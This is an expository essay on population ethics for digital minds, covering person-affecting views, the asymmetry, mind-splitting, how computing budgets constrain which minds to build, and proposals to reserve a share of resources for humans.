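Person-affecting views rank futures partly by whose lives they contain, as well as by how many there are and how well they go. Many of these views hold that an outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. They also hold that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, since there would be nobody for whom non-existence was worse. Together, these claims imply that creating a happy digital mind doesn't make an outcome better if it affects nobody else. The philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan for this attitude is that we are in favour of "making people happy, but neutral about making happy people".

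### Six versions and their verdicts

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* sorts these views by whose welfare they disregard. Hong's *Group prioritarianism* (2024) distinguishes strong views from weak ones, and Bader's *Person-affecting utilitarianism* defends a view that compares only populations of the same size. The table applies six person-affecting views to the four futures, assuming that the ten billion humans exist now and the digital minds do not.

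| Version | What decides the ranking | Verdict on the four futures |
|---|---|---|
| Presentism | The welfare of everyone alive at the time of the choice | Human-only first, the rest tied |
| Necessitarianism | The welfare of everyone who will exist whichever option people choose | Human-only first, the rest tied |
| Actualism | The welfare of everyone who ever exists in the actual world | Depends on which future people choose |
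| Strong view | An outcome is better or worse only if someone is better or worse off in it | Human-only above each of the others; silent about the rest unless they contain the same minds |
| Weak view | The strong view's test is one consideration among several | Depends on the weight of the other considerations |
| Bader's view | Total welfare, but only between populations of the same size | High, Middling, Low; silent about Human-only |

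Presentism and necessitarianism agree here but can differ in other cases. If the same digital minds were going to exist whatever people chose, necessitarianism would count their welfare, but presentism still wouldn't. If the project were two centuries away, presentism would rank all four futures equally, because none of them would affect anyone alive now. Necessitarianism might do the same, since today's decision would change who meets whom and therefore which humans are born. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on a strict person-affecting view, harm to such future humans would give us no duty to avoid creating super-beneficiaries. The same reasoning implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and they expect most people to reject a strict view because of implications like this.

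Under actualism, which choice is right depends on which one people make, so the theory can't guide someone who hasn't yet decided. Suppose never existing counts as zero. If people choose the Human-only future, only the humans are actual, and the choice was right because each of them is a point better off than in the High future. If people choose the High future, 10^15 digital minds are also actual, and that choice was right because their 10^17 points count.

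On a strong view, the Human-only future is better than High because ten billion people are better off in it and nobody is worse off. If the humans lost nothing, the view would not rank the two futures. Hong explains why it couldn't rank them as equally good. Suppose that humans stay at 50 in every future and that the same minds exist in Low and Middling. Middling is better than Low because it is better for those minds. If Low and Human-only were equally good, Middling would have to be better than Human-only, although nobody would be better off.

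A weak view could favour any of the futures. Suppose it adds up everyone's welfare but multiplies changes in existing people's welfare by a fixed weight. That weight would have to be about 100,000 to rank Human-only above Low and about ten million to rank it above High. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that giving existing people some extra weight might appeal more widely than a strict view, but a modest weight would not change the total view's ranking of these futures.

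Bader refuses to compare populations of different sizes because "better for" is a relation between two lives, and a person who never exists has no life to compare. He also rejects the idea of value from the point of view of the universe, which he thinks treats people as containers of value. Parfit compared the Repugnant Conclusion to finding the most milk in a heap of bottles that hold one drop each. Bader extends the analogy to critical-level views, which he says only make the bottles leak, since they subtract a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding up the total.

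Bader's ranking leaves many pairs of futures incomparable. Parfit, in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, says that cases with different numbers of people raise the hardest questions, and the ranking does not answer them. Even one extra mind makes the High future with 10^15 + 1 digital minds incomparable with the Low future with 10^15, and nobody could control the size of such a large population that exactly. The ranking also could not place Human-only above a digital future that left every human at −50. In *The asymmetry*, Bader gives a separate account of reasons for action, on which enough harm to existing people does count against creating happy ones.

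Any view that denies value to adding happy lives also has to answer an argument by Tomi Francis. *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT, 2024) sets it out. (Thornley posts online as EJT.) In the argument's example, a hundred people already exist and ten billion others might.

| Outcome | The hundred | The ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | do not exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

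B seems better than A, because the hundred gain and the added people have good lives. C seems better than B, because the hundred lose one point each while ten billion people gain 59 each. C must then be better than A, although it differs from A only in having more happy people.

A defender can reply that B is better than A only when C is unavailable, since choosing B when C is possible wrongs the people who could have lived at 100. EJT finds it odd to call this a wrong when those people live as well as everyone else. Giving a stranger £10 instead of £11 doesn't harm the stranger in any ordinary sense. But the reply has a precedent in necessitarianism, which already lets the available options affect the ranking.

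### A few miserable minds in a happy population

The two claims that make adding happy lives neutral also make adding miserable ones neutral. If existing can't be better or worse for a person than never existing, a tormented mind is no worse off than if nobody had built it. Most people find that unacceptable, so many defenders of person-affecting views add the asymmetry, which holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is neutral.

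Person-affecting theorists who count a future mind's misery but not its happiness have to explain the difference. A common answer is that failing to create a happy mind leaves nobody to complain. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Eve, who would have sixty years of happiness and no suffering. If nobody presses it, there is no Eve to complain, whereas a miserable mind, once created, could object. The philosopher Timothy Sprigge replied to an earlier version of this argument that a happy child would have just as good a reason to be grateful.

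Bader offers an explanation that doesn't rely on complaints. A thoroughly miserable life is better the shorter it is. Someone committed to shortening such a life whenever that would improve it would have to do so before every moment at which it might exist, so they couldn't consistently create it. There is no such reason to cut a happy life short, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to create one.

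Suppose that one in a million of the High future's digital minds has a welfare level of −50 instead of 100. These 10^9 minds have a total welfare of −5 × 10^10. On the total view, the change lowers the future's value by only about 0.00015%. On a necessitarian view with the asymmetry, the other digital minds add nothing to the score. The High future scores 4.9 × 10^11 for the humans minus 5 × 10^10 for the miserable minds, which is 4.4 × 10^11. The misery lowers the score five times as much as the humans' combined loss of one point each. Even the Low future, where every digital mind is at 1, now ranks above High.

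Benefits to humans could still outweigh the misery, but the benefit required grows with the number of digital minds. With 10^15 digital minds, each human would have to gain five points, from 50 to 55, to match the Human-only future. With a thousand times as many minds and the same rate of misery, each human would have to gain 5,000 points.

Very large populations also make some misery hard to avoid. If each mind has an independent chance p of a miserable life, the chance that none of N minds is miserable is (1 − p)^N, or roughly e^(−pN) when p is small. With 10^15 minds and a one in 10^15 chance for each, the chance of at least one miserable life is about 63%. For a 99% chance of no miserable lives, the chance for each mind would have to be about one in 10^17. Under this version of the asymmetry, if humans gain nothing from the digital minds, one miserable life is enough to make the future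 worse than one without them. The view therefore counts against nearly every vast digital future. It also counts against a long human future, since some future children will have miserable lives.

Software could help here, because an operator can test one mind and then run exact copies in identical conditions. The copies would share its happiness, and their chances of misery would not be independent. But they would also share any fault the test missed. A one-in-a-million chance that every mind lives at −50 has the same expected loss, 5 × 10^10, as the certainty that one mind in a million does.

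Defenders can soften the result by letting happy new lives offset miserable ones. Thornley distinguishes three versions. A "very hard" view forbids creating happy lives if doing so also creates any miserable ones or makes existing people worse off. A "hard" view allows offsetting among the new lives but still forbids making existing people worse off. A "soft" view permits both if the new lives are good enough. The very hard view therefore forbids the High future, with its billion miserable minds. The hard view forbids it only because the humans lose a point, and the soft view permits it but, like the other two, doesn't require anyone to build it.

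Bader accepts offsetting, because otherwise one miserable life would count against adding any group, however happy its other members were. His test is to imagine shortening all the new lives together. If that would improve the group's welfare as a whole, there is a reason not to create the group. In the High future, shortening the lives would remove far more happiness than misery, so on this test the misery gives no overall reason against creating the minds.

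Offsetting can even give a reason to create happy minds. Shulman and Bostrom describe asymmetric views that require the future's net welfare to stay above zero. If a billion minds at −50 were going to exist anyway, with nothing yet to offset them, 500 million minds at 100 would bring the sum back to zero. The rest of the quadrillion would add nothing. Such a view counts much less strongly against digital futures, but it again allows the trade that Knutsson rejects, in which contented minds make up for someone else's torment.

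Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, finds many difficulties in combining the asymmetry with a plausible treatment of uncertainty. Bader discusses one that matters for digital minds because their number would be uncertain. Almost everything is forbidden if any chance of a population that should not exist rules out an action, but almost nothing is forbidden if any chance of an acceptable population is enough to permit it. Bader suggests comparing how much shortening the new lives would help in the bad cases with how much it would harm in the good ones. This requires comparing welfare differences across populations of different sizes, but not comparing the populations themselves.

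### Once the minds exist

Shulman and Bostrom point out that the complications of person-affecting views "drop away" once digital minds have been created. The High future's digital minds would then be present people, and they would exist whichever option anyone chose next, so presentism and necessitarianism would count them in full. Bader's view would also count them in full in any choice that left the number of lives unchanged.

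Suppose someone then proposed giving the digital minds all the resources that keep the humans at 49. Reducing ten billion people to a neutral life would remove 4.9 × 10^11 points of welfare, or 0.00049 for each digital mind. If the transfer raised every digital mind by more than that, a presentist who adds up welfare would have to favour it. The same presentist would have opposed creating the digital minds because each human would lose one point, but would favour taking the remaining 49 now that the minds exist.

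A presentist who foresees this has a much stronger reason to prevent the minds from existing, because each human would probably lose 50 points instead of one. Another option is to protect the humans in advance. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve the humans' share, though they ask whether engineering consent in this way would be objectionable. The protection would have to bind the presentist too, because presentism implies that the agreement should be broken once the minds exist.

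This change over time fits the common-sense view that people are free not to have children but must make sacrifices for any they do have. Lukas Gloor, who defends person-affecting views in a comment on EJT's post, uses parenthood as a model for what creators owe to those they create. But parents rarely have a child whose needs could absorb everything they own, whereas the combined needs of digital minds could absorb everything humanity owns.

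Under presentism, even a few existing minds could have enormous claims. If an operator ran one of them faster to give it more subjective years, the whole gain would count, because it would go to someone who already exists. Presentism would also weigh against deleting an old mind to free hardware for a new one, as operators commonly do with software versions, because the old mind's lost years would count and the new mind's happiness would not.

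### Two designs, one happier

Suppose a company is about to start one new digital mind and has two designs. One would produce Amy, with a welfare level of 1, and the other would produce a different mind, Bobby, with a level of 100. The choice affects nobody else. Almost everyone would say that the company should choose Bobby's design, but neither choice is better or worse for anyone who would exist either way. Presentism and necessitarianism therefore rank the two designs equally, and a strong view does not rank them. This is the non-identity problem. If Amy's design saved existing people any money, necessitarianism would favour it.

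The non-identity problem arises for humans because waiting a few months to conceive produces a different child. For software, it's often unclear whether a change of design would produce a different mind or make the same one happier. If a program has an adjustable mood setting, a higher setting might be better for the same mind, and a strong person-affecting view would then favour it. A company that preferred the cheaper, unhappier design could avoid criticism by changing enough other features that the result counted as a different mind.

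Francis also argues against a defender who insists that neither design is better. Suppose Adam already exists and there are three options.

| Option | Adam | Eve | Steve |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 99 | 100 | does not exist |
| E | 100 | 99 | does not exist |
| F | 99 | does not exist | 1 |

D and E are equally good, because they differ only in that two people's welfare levels are swapped. E is better than F, because Adam gains a point and the new person is much happier. D must therefore be better than F. But Adam fares equally well in D and F, so the whole improvement comes from creating Eve instead of Steve.

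A principle that compares two outcomes only by the welfare of the minds that exist in both can also rank outcomes in a circle. Suppose the first option runs mind X at welfare 50 and mind Y at 40, the second runs Y at 50 and Z at 40, and the third runs Z at 50 and X at 40. The principle ranks the second above the first because Y is better off, the third above the second because Z is better off, and the first above the third because X is better off. *The Person Affecting Restriction* reports that the principle leads to inconsistent orderings of this general kind in non-identity cases.

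Bader's view avoids the problem when both outcomes contain the same number of people. It compares total welfare regardless of who the people are, so Bobby's design is better. Other defenders of person-affecting views don't rank outcomes and ask only what people may do. "Narrow" views permit either design, while "wide" views require Bobby's because they treat Amy and Bobby as counterparts, as if they were one person who could have either life.

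EJT objects to narrow views by adding a third option, in which the company runs both minds at 10. If running Amy alone at 1 is still permissible, the company may reject an option that is better for Amy and adds only another good life. If running both is permissible, the company may reduce Bobby from 100 to 10 just to create a mediocre life. If only running Bobby alone is permissible, adding the new option makes it wrong to run Amy alone, even though the new option is itself wrong. EJT compares this to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when he heard there was also cherry.

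Wide views have trouble when the company makes two decisions in sequence. It may start Amy today, since her life is worth living, and it may decline to start Bobby tomorrow, since nobody has to create happy minds. But if a single command starts Amy and leaves Bobby unstarted, a wide view forbids it. The view could also forbid the sequence, but then a company that once declined to create a very happy mind could not later create a merely happy one. EJT argues that neither the number of commands nor a decision made years ago should matter.

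Gloor replies that such cases are a problem only for someone who expects one theory to determine what is best for both existing and possible people. He thinks someone can care mainly about existing people and owe possible ones only a minimum of decency. That minimum rules out creating an unhappy child when a happier one was possible at almost no sacrifice, so the company should choose Bobby's design if it costs about the same. Gloor concedes that he still needs to answer the sequential cases, and he leans towards a wide view that is strict in some of them and lenient in others. His approach works well for individual designs, but it doesn't specify how much existing people should give up to make a quadrillion new minds happier.

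### Splitting an existing mind

Person-affecting views also have to cover minds that split. Thornley imagines surgeons dividing Anna's brain between two new bodies. The resulting people, Lefty and Righty, each share her memories and continue her stream of consciousness. Without the split, Anna's life contains 80 units of welfare. With it, she has 70 before the split, and Lefty and Righty each have a further 100 afterwards. An operator could do much the same to a digital mind by copying it as it runs.

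If both branches are new people whose happiness doesn't count, the split lowers the score from 80 to 70. But the split seems better for Anna. She would gain if only Lefty survived, since his life continues hers in every way that could matter, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could then make her worse off. The view therefore ranks the split as worse, even though it seems better for the one existing person and is good for everybody else. Bader's view doesn't rank the two options, because the split increases the number of people.

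Counting only Lefty would be arbitrary, since the branches start out alike. Counting each branch at half weight fails in a different case.

| Option | Anna before any split | Lefty | Righty | Score at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 80 | does not exist | does not exist | 80 |
| Unequal split | 10 | 90 | 10 | 60 |
| Equal split | 10 | 60 | 60 | 70 |

If the unequal split produced only Lefty, Anna would get 100 points of good life instead of 80, and Righty's existence takes nothing away from her. The equal split has a higher total than the unequal one and shares it more evenly, so Thornley concludes that it is even better for Anna. Half weights nevertheless rank the equal split below not splitting.

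The remaining option is to count every branch in full, but a person-affecting view that does this faces the same problems as the total view. Suppose ten billion existing digital minds would each have a welfare of 50. If each splits at once into 100,000 branches with a welfare of 1, total welfare rises from 5 × 10^11 to 10^15. A person-affecting view that adds up welfare must favour the split, even though the result looks just like the Low future's digital population. It can also favour adding a happy branch to one mind over relieving another mind's suffering.

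A defender of a person-affecting view might attribute the problem to adding up value across branches and adopt a different rule, such as one that limits how much barely good branches can contribute. Thornley answers that the same rule could let the total view avoid the original Repugnant Conclusion, so the rule gives no reason to prefer a person-affecting view.

A better reply for defenders is that splitting benefits someone who already exists, while creating a stranger doesn't. Thornley acknowledges this difference but thinks the results are about as hard to accept. For gambles in which people sacrifice nearly everything for a tiny chance of many future branches, he admits that he has no further arguments and reports only that he finds little comfort in the benefit to oneself. A reader who sees person-affecting views mainly as a way to respect existing people's interests may reasonably disagree.

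The argument is more damaging for anyone who wants protection against enormous numbers of barely good minds. A company could start one digital mind, and a person-affecting view would treat this as neutral if it affected nobody else. That mind would then be an existing person, and if branches count in full, the view would favour splitting it into a quadrillion branches worth 1 each over letting it live a single life worth 50.

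## What each theory would build with limited computing power

A mind that splits into a quadrillion branches needs hardware to run them all. Any civilisation has a limited supply of chips and energy, which could run an enormous number of simple minds or a smaller number of rich ones. Human parents can make a similar choice by having fewer children and spending more on each, but they can't decide how much happiness a child will get from the money. The designer of a digital mind might be able to set its size, speed, usual mood and lifespan. People who hold different axiologies would then choose to build different minds.

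### Three designs on one budget

In the four futures, a digital mind needed the same computing power whether it lived at level 1 or level 100. Suppose instead that better lives need more, and that a civilisation must use all its 10^18 units of computing power on one of three designs.

| Design | Welfare | Cost of each mind | Number of minds | Total | Critical-level | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
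| Basic | 1 | 1 | 10^18 | 10^18 | −9 × 10^18 | 1 |
| Comfortable | 50 | 100 | 10^16 | 5 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^17 | 50 |
| Excellent | 100 | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^17 | 9 × 10^16 | 100 |

Basic is best on the total view, Comfortable on the critical-level view with a level of 10, and Excellent on the average view. The table leaves out the ten billion humans, who are too few to change any of these results.

The total view ranks the three kinds of mind by welfare per unit of computing power, which is 1 for Basic, 0.5 for Comfortable and 0.1 for Excellent, so it favours Basic. The critical-level view ranks them by (w − α) / c, where w is a mind's welfare, α is the critical level and c is the computing power the mind uses. Basic is then best only if α is below about 0.5, so even a very low critical level can change the answer. Comfortable is best from there up to about 44, and Excellent is best between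 44 and 100. If α is above 100, building nothing is best.

On the average view, most of the computing power adds little. As in the High future, the first trillion minds provide about 99% of the possible gain and would use only a thousandth of the budget. Background animals change this result too. Comfortable has the highest average if there are more than about 1.25 × 10^15 neutral lives in the background, and Basic does if there are more than about 9.8 × 10^17. An averagist who counts only past mammals, at the low estimate of 6.6 × 10^17, would therefore build Comfortable minds, while one who also counts fish would build Basic ones.

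A necessitarian gives no weight to the welfare of these minds and would build whichever design did the most for people who will exist anyway. If unconscious software served those people better, a necessitarian would build that instead of minds.

### What a society with the wrong theory would lose

With fixed resources, the total view might favour vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare, while critical-level or variable-value views might favour a smaller population with higher welfare. Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill make this point in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's collection *Better Futures* (2025), and argue that a choice like this could determine most of the future's value. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* concludes that a society with the wrong population ethics could easily lose almost everything it might have achieved, and that there is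 often no safe option that most reasonable views would consider great.

Value here is defined by gambles. A future has a tenth of the best future's value if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. On the total view, an averagist society that built Excellent minds would achieve 10% of the possible value. On the average view, a totalist society that built Basic minds would achieve 1% of the possible value, if nobody else counted toward the average. On the critical-level view, that totalist society would do worse than extinction, because the Basic minds would subtract more than twenty times as much value as the best design could add.

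On the critical-level view, if a society used just 4.3% of its computing power to run Basic minds and the rest to run Comfortable minds, the Basic minds would cancel out all the value of the Comfortable ones.

But building Comfortable minds is a fairly safe option in this example. It achieves the best possible result on the critical-level view and half of the best possible result on each of the other two. Whether such a compromise exists depends on the invented figures for how much computing power each kind of mind needs. If a Comfortable mind needed 10,000 units instead of 100, this option would achieve only 0.5% of the best possible result on the total view.

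More generally, suppose that a mind at welfare w needs w^k units of computing power, and that 1 is the lowest positive level anyone can build. If k is above 1, each further point of welfare takes more computing power than the last, and the total view favours minds at level 1. The critical-level view favours the level that maximises (w − α) / w^k, which is w = kα / (k − 1). The table gives that level for α = 10, and how well a society that built such minds would do on the total view.

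| Cost of a mind | Best welfare level on the critical-level view | Share of the best possible result on the total view |
|---|---|---|
| w^1.1 | 110 | 63% |
| w^1.5 | 30 | 18% |
| w^2 | 20 | 5% |
| w^3 | 15 | 0.4% |

A society that wrongly adopted the critical-level view would therefore lose almost all the value it could have created only if good lives took far more computing power than barely good ones. The opposite mistake is worse at every value of k in the table, because minds at level 1 always count as a loss when the critical level is 10.

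The three theories agree if every design needs the same amount of computing power. At one unit per mind, 10^18 Excellent minds give the highest total, the highest average and the highest critical-level score. All three theories also rank Excellent first if the other two designs keep their original requirements and an Excellent mind needs less than 100 units.

Nobody knows how a mind's welfare grows with its computing power. Shulman and Bostrom consider minds of every size, from the scale of an insect to one with more computing power than all of humanity. The most welfare comes from huge numbers of tiny minds if welfare grows more slowly than computing power, and from a few giant minds if it grows faster. In the first case, insects may already have a greater combined capacity for welfare than humans. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the human size is the most efficient. Even if it were, a designer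 could save computing power by leaving out the parts of the brain that process detailed vision, since blind people seem to be just as aware as anyone else. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents expected welfare to grow more slowly than computing power, because a more intelligent mind may make finer distinctions without feeling much more joy.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the best uses of resources produce far more value per unit of resources than almost any others. In a preliminary survey they cite, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If software took little computing power to produce such intense experiences, a society could still lose most of the possible value by choosing a slightly inferior design. But that choice would be a mistake about engineering or about what makes a life good, and the total,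 average and critical-level views might all count it as a loss.

Designers would also choose how long each mind lives. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention digital beings that run for a single task and then shut down. Suppose one chip can run either a hundred minds for a year each or one mind for a hundred years, and that a year-long life is worth 5 and a century-long one 50, because later years add less. The short lives total 500, ten times the value of the long one. Subtracting a critical level of 10 from each life, however, gives the short lives a score of −500 and the long life 40. Depending on the theory, shutting minds down after each task could be the best use of the chip or worse than leaving it idle.

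### When competition chooses the design

Companies, rather than philosophers, may decide which digital minds get built. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the median respondent expected companies to produce 65% of the digital minds that exist ten years after the first is created, and governments 15%. Some respondents thought companies would have little reason to build minds with enormous capacities for welfare, since many small, simple systems would be cheaper and easier to manage. Something like the Basic population could therefore arise even if nobody accepted the total view.

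Robin Hanson, an economist who studies emulations (digital copies of particular human brains), told Gizmodo one way this might happen. If firms can make emulations quickly, the wage for each job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. For example, if a year of hardware costs $1,000 and a million copies share a training cost of $1 million, the wage for the year is $1,001 plus that extra amount.

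In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) reaches a similar conclusion from population growth. Average income has risen over the past two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Emulations that could copy themselves freely might double their numbers in days, faster than any economy could grow. Average income would then fall until the emulations could no longer afford to copy themselves often.

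Low income need not mean low welfare. Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2016), points out that almost all animals, and almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, have in effect lived on near-subsistence wages. For software, subsistence means hardware and electricity, and a mind with only that much income need not feel hungry or cold. Hanson expects most emulations to work very hard but be glad they exist. Econlib objects that employers would mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. Such workers might still be content. Their welfare could be very high if welfare consists in getting what one wants, but it might be close to zero if a good life requires friendship and play.

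Bostrom describes a harsher possibility, in which the fittest minds do nothing but intense, repetitive work. Humans value jokes, art and games partly because those tastes helped our ancestors, but the same tastes may not help a mind that competes for hardware. In another scenario, emulations outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised software, until the economy is full of complex activity and nobody in it is conscious. Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome, and sees no strong reason for or against treating them as the default.

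Competition rewards output per unit of hardware rather than welfare, so even someone who holds the total view has no reason to trust it. Suppose a variant of the Basic design works 2% faster because constant anxiety keeps it alert, but its life is at level −1. Firms would switch to it, and 10^18 of these minds would subtract 10^18 from the total instead of adding it. Respondents to Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether competition would raise or lower welfare. Happier minds might be more productive and easier to sell, but developers might neglect welfare, assign monotonous tasks or cause suffering in training. The median forecast for the overall welfare of digital minds was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, but a fifth of respondents expected it to be negative.

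Bostrom thinks that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably prevent the bad outcomes. It might be a world government or a stable alliance. A singleton could tax the most single-mindedly productive kinds of mind and subsidise the others, whereas a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals. If competition led to minds at −1, all three impersonal theories would favour such a policy. If competition led to Basic minds and the policy replaced them with Comfortable ones, the average would rise from 1 to 50 and the critical-level score would go from very bad to good, but the total would halve.

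### How a mind could become a super-beneficiary

If excellent minds needed few resources, the total, average and critical-level views would agree about which digital minds to build. Humans would then look like an inefficient way to produce welfare. Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries, including rapid copying, low living costs, fast thinking, freedom from the pains that evolution gave us, easily satisfied wants and being built at the most efficient size.

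The other three concern how good a life can be. One is a wider range of feeling, with pleasures more intense than any human brain can produce. Another is a greater share of goods whose value doesn't depend entirely on how someone feels. For example, a digital mind might maintain more friendships, and deeper ones, than a human can, or pursue elaborate projects without losing motivation.

The last is stronger preferences, which Shulman and Bostrom consider the most problematic. Economists usually represent a person's preferences with numbers, but multiplying all the numbers by a thousand describes the same choices, so we can't use them to tell whether one mind wants something more than another does. Some methods solve this by giving each mind's preferences equal weight, which mostly rules out super-beneficiaries of this kind. But they could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a person.

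*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* challenges several items on the list. Rapid copying could make digital minds numerous, but it doesn't show that each would use resources efficiently. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might repeat it forever, which would be a poor life if the best lives contain a balance of goods. The post also casts doubt on whether the most intense possible pleasure differs between minds. If it doesn't, digital minds would need other advantages, such as speed or lower costs.

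These doubts leave fewer routes to super-beneficiaries but don't rule them all out. Low costs and fast thinking would be enough if a fast mind's welfare grows with the time it experiences. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that super-beneficiaries would matter much within ten years. The median estimate of such minds' share of all digital welfare was 7.5%. The most common answer was zero, but the mean was 23% because a minority expected a few super-beneficiaries to account for most of the total.

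### Replacing one human at a time

Hong uses super-beneficiaries to argue that most theories of population value favour replacing humanity. If the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times the human's welfare, Hong's principle of "Beneficent Replacement" implies that having the ten is better, other things being equal.

If a hundred humans use all the available resources, the principle implies that replacing one of them with ten super-beneficiaries is an improvement, and so is each later replacement. After a hundred replacements, there are a thousand super-beneficiaries and no humans. If "better than" is transitive, this final population is better than every earlier one, including those in which humans and super-beneficiaries live together.

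The table applies four theories to the first and last steps, with humans at welfare level 50 and super-beneficiaries at 5,000. The prioritarian theory adds up the square roots of people's welfare levels.

| Theory | 100 humans | 99 humans and 10 super-beneficiaries | 1,000 super-beneficiaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 5,000 | 54,950 | 5,000,000 |
| Average view | 50 | 504 | 5,000 |
| Critical-level view, level 10 | 4,000 | 53,860 | 4,990,000 |
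| Prioritarian view | 707 | 1,407 | 70,711 |

Under a theory that gives priority to the worse off, value rises more slowly as welfare increases, but it still rises. If value is the square root of welfare, a super-beneficiary with a welfare of 5,000 counts for as much as ten humans with a welfare of 50. Hong also considers a theory on which welfare above the human maximum adds no extra value. The replacement is still an improvement on that theory, because ten lives as good as the best human life are worth more than one.

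A critical-level view can reject the replacement only if its critical level, α, is extremely high (above 5,550), because the replacement changes the score by 10 × (5,000 − α) − (50 − α), or 49,950 − 9α. A view with a level that high ranks an empty world above both populations, so it gives no support to human survival.

Strong person-affecting views reject the principle. Nobody is better off after the swap, since the ten super-beneficiaries would otherwise not have existed. If the human is already alive and the swap takes away their resources, that human is worse off. If the swap only means that a future human is never born, a strong view doesn't rank the two populations. Weak person-affecting views can accept the swap, because they let gains in total or average welfare outweigh its failure to benefit anyone.

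Hong wants a theory on which replacing humanity makes the world worse, not just no better, and he wants to base it on welfare alone. Many people would instead appeal to the value of human culture or to a duty not to push existing people aside. Hong doesn't dismiss these reasons, but he thinks people who care only about welfare and consequences should also have a reason to protect humanity.

### Giving priority to the worse-off group

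Hong's own theory, group prioritarianism, gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. It adds up the welfare within each group, applies a function g that rises ever more slowly to each total, and adds the results. If the two groups are humans and super-beneficiaries, the value of an outcome is g(human welfare) + g(super-beneficiary welfare). Once the super-beneficiaries have an enormous amount of welfare, increasing it adds little value, so keeping one more human can be better than adding ten more super-beneficiaries.

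Suppose super-beneficiaries produce 1,000 times as much welfare per unit of resources as humans, and g is the square root. If humans get x% of all resources and super-beneficiaries get y%, the value is √x + √(1,000y). This is highest when a small amount of extra resources would add the same value to either group, so 1/√x = √1,000/√y, and y = 1,000x. Humans then get about 0.1% and super-beneficiaries about 99.9%. If super-beneficiaries were 10,000 times as efficient as humans, the human share would be about 0.01%, which matches the division Shulman and Bostrom suggested.

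Hong finds this match striking, but it depends on choosing the square root. With a logarithm, each group gets half. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, humans get about 9% with a fourth root and about a billionth with g(w) = w^0.75. The theory gives a reason for humans to get something, but their share can't be determined until someone justifies a particular function.

The theory also needs a rule about which groups count. It becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each individual is a separate group, and something like the total view if everyone belongs to one group. Hong suggests counting groups that help explain large differences in welfare, such as humans and super-beneficiaries. He leaves the details open but thinks our judgements about fair distribution should help settle them.

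Without some restriction, dividing people into more groups would raise a population's value under the theory. On the square-root version, a single group with a total of 1,000 has a value of about 31.6. If its bald members became a separate group and suffered slight oppression, so that the two groups had totals of 490 and 500, the value would rise to about 44.5. Hong avoids this by refusing to compare populations that contain different groups. As a result, he can't say that creating a group through oppression makes the world worse, or whether adding the first super-beneficiaries to a human world makes it better or worse.

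The restriction also seems to threaten his main conclusion. A world with only super-beneficiaries no longer has the human group, so it might be impossible to compare it with a mixed world. Hong could reply that humans who lived earlier still count as part of that world's human group, since he counts past members when he discusses the ancient Egyptians. Another difficulty is that each replacement could introduce a new kind of mind. Hong dismisses this case because each kind would count as a separate group only if people treated it completely differently. He may be dismissing it too quickly, since Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat.

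Counting past members brings back the Egyptian problem, because whether to give a chocolate bar to an Egyptian or to an equally well-off foreigner could depend on how well the pharaohs' subjects lived. Hong accepts this and compares it to reparations, which also depend on what happened to earlier members of a group. Unlike the average view, his theory never implies that the good lives of ancient Egyptians make it bad for humanity to continue.

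Hong's most worrying case involves a few extremely rich royals and a vast population with barely good lives. If g levels off sharply enough, adding one mediocre life to the royal group is better than doubling the welfare of everyone in the vast population. Neither of Hong's example functions goes that far, but the logarithm comes close. With the logarithm, if there are ten royals at level 1,000, adding one person at 110 to their group is better than making each of a quadrillion barely good lives 1% better. Hong replies that any theory that protects humans from super-beneficiaries will sometimes favour a small or inefficient group. Hong adds that a theory that always favoured the larger population might require humans to give everything to insects.

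### Leaving a share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom defend their 0.01% share for humans by arguing that each side gives up very little, which requires no new theory of value. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, this division might be more than 90% as good as humans having everything. It therefore seems better to make this division more likely and to make it less likely that either side gets everything.

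*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the 90% figure is unexplained. The reason is presumably that extra wealth does little for someone already very rich, but the post notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested that an advanced civilisation might discover expensive new ways to make human lives better. The figure also depends on growth, because the economy would have to be 10,000 times as large (slightly more than thirteen doublings) for 0.01% of it to equal everything humans have today.

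With the budget of 10^18 units, the human share would be 10^14, or 10,000 units for each of ten billion people. Setting this aside would reduce the achievable value by at most 0.01% on the total and critical-level views, and by almost nothing on the average view. A necessitarian would welcome it. Dividing the budget between humans and digital minds is therefore much easier than dividing it between Basic and Comfortable minds, where spending 4.3% on the wrong design could cancel out the value of everything else. Basic minds count as harmful on a critical-level view, while a small population of humans at level 50 does not count as very harmful on any of these theories.

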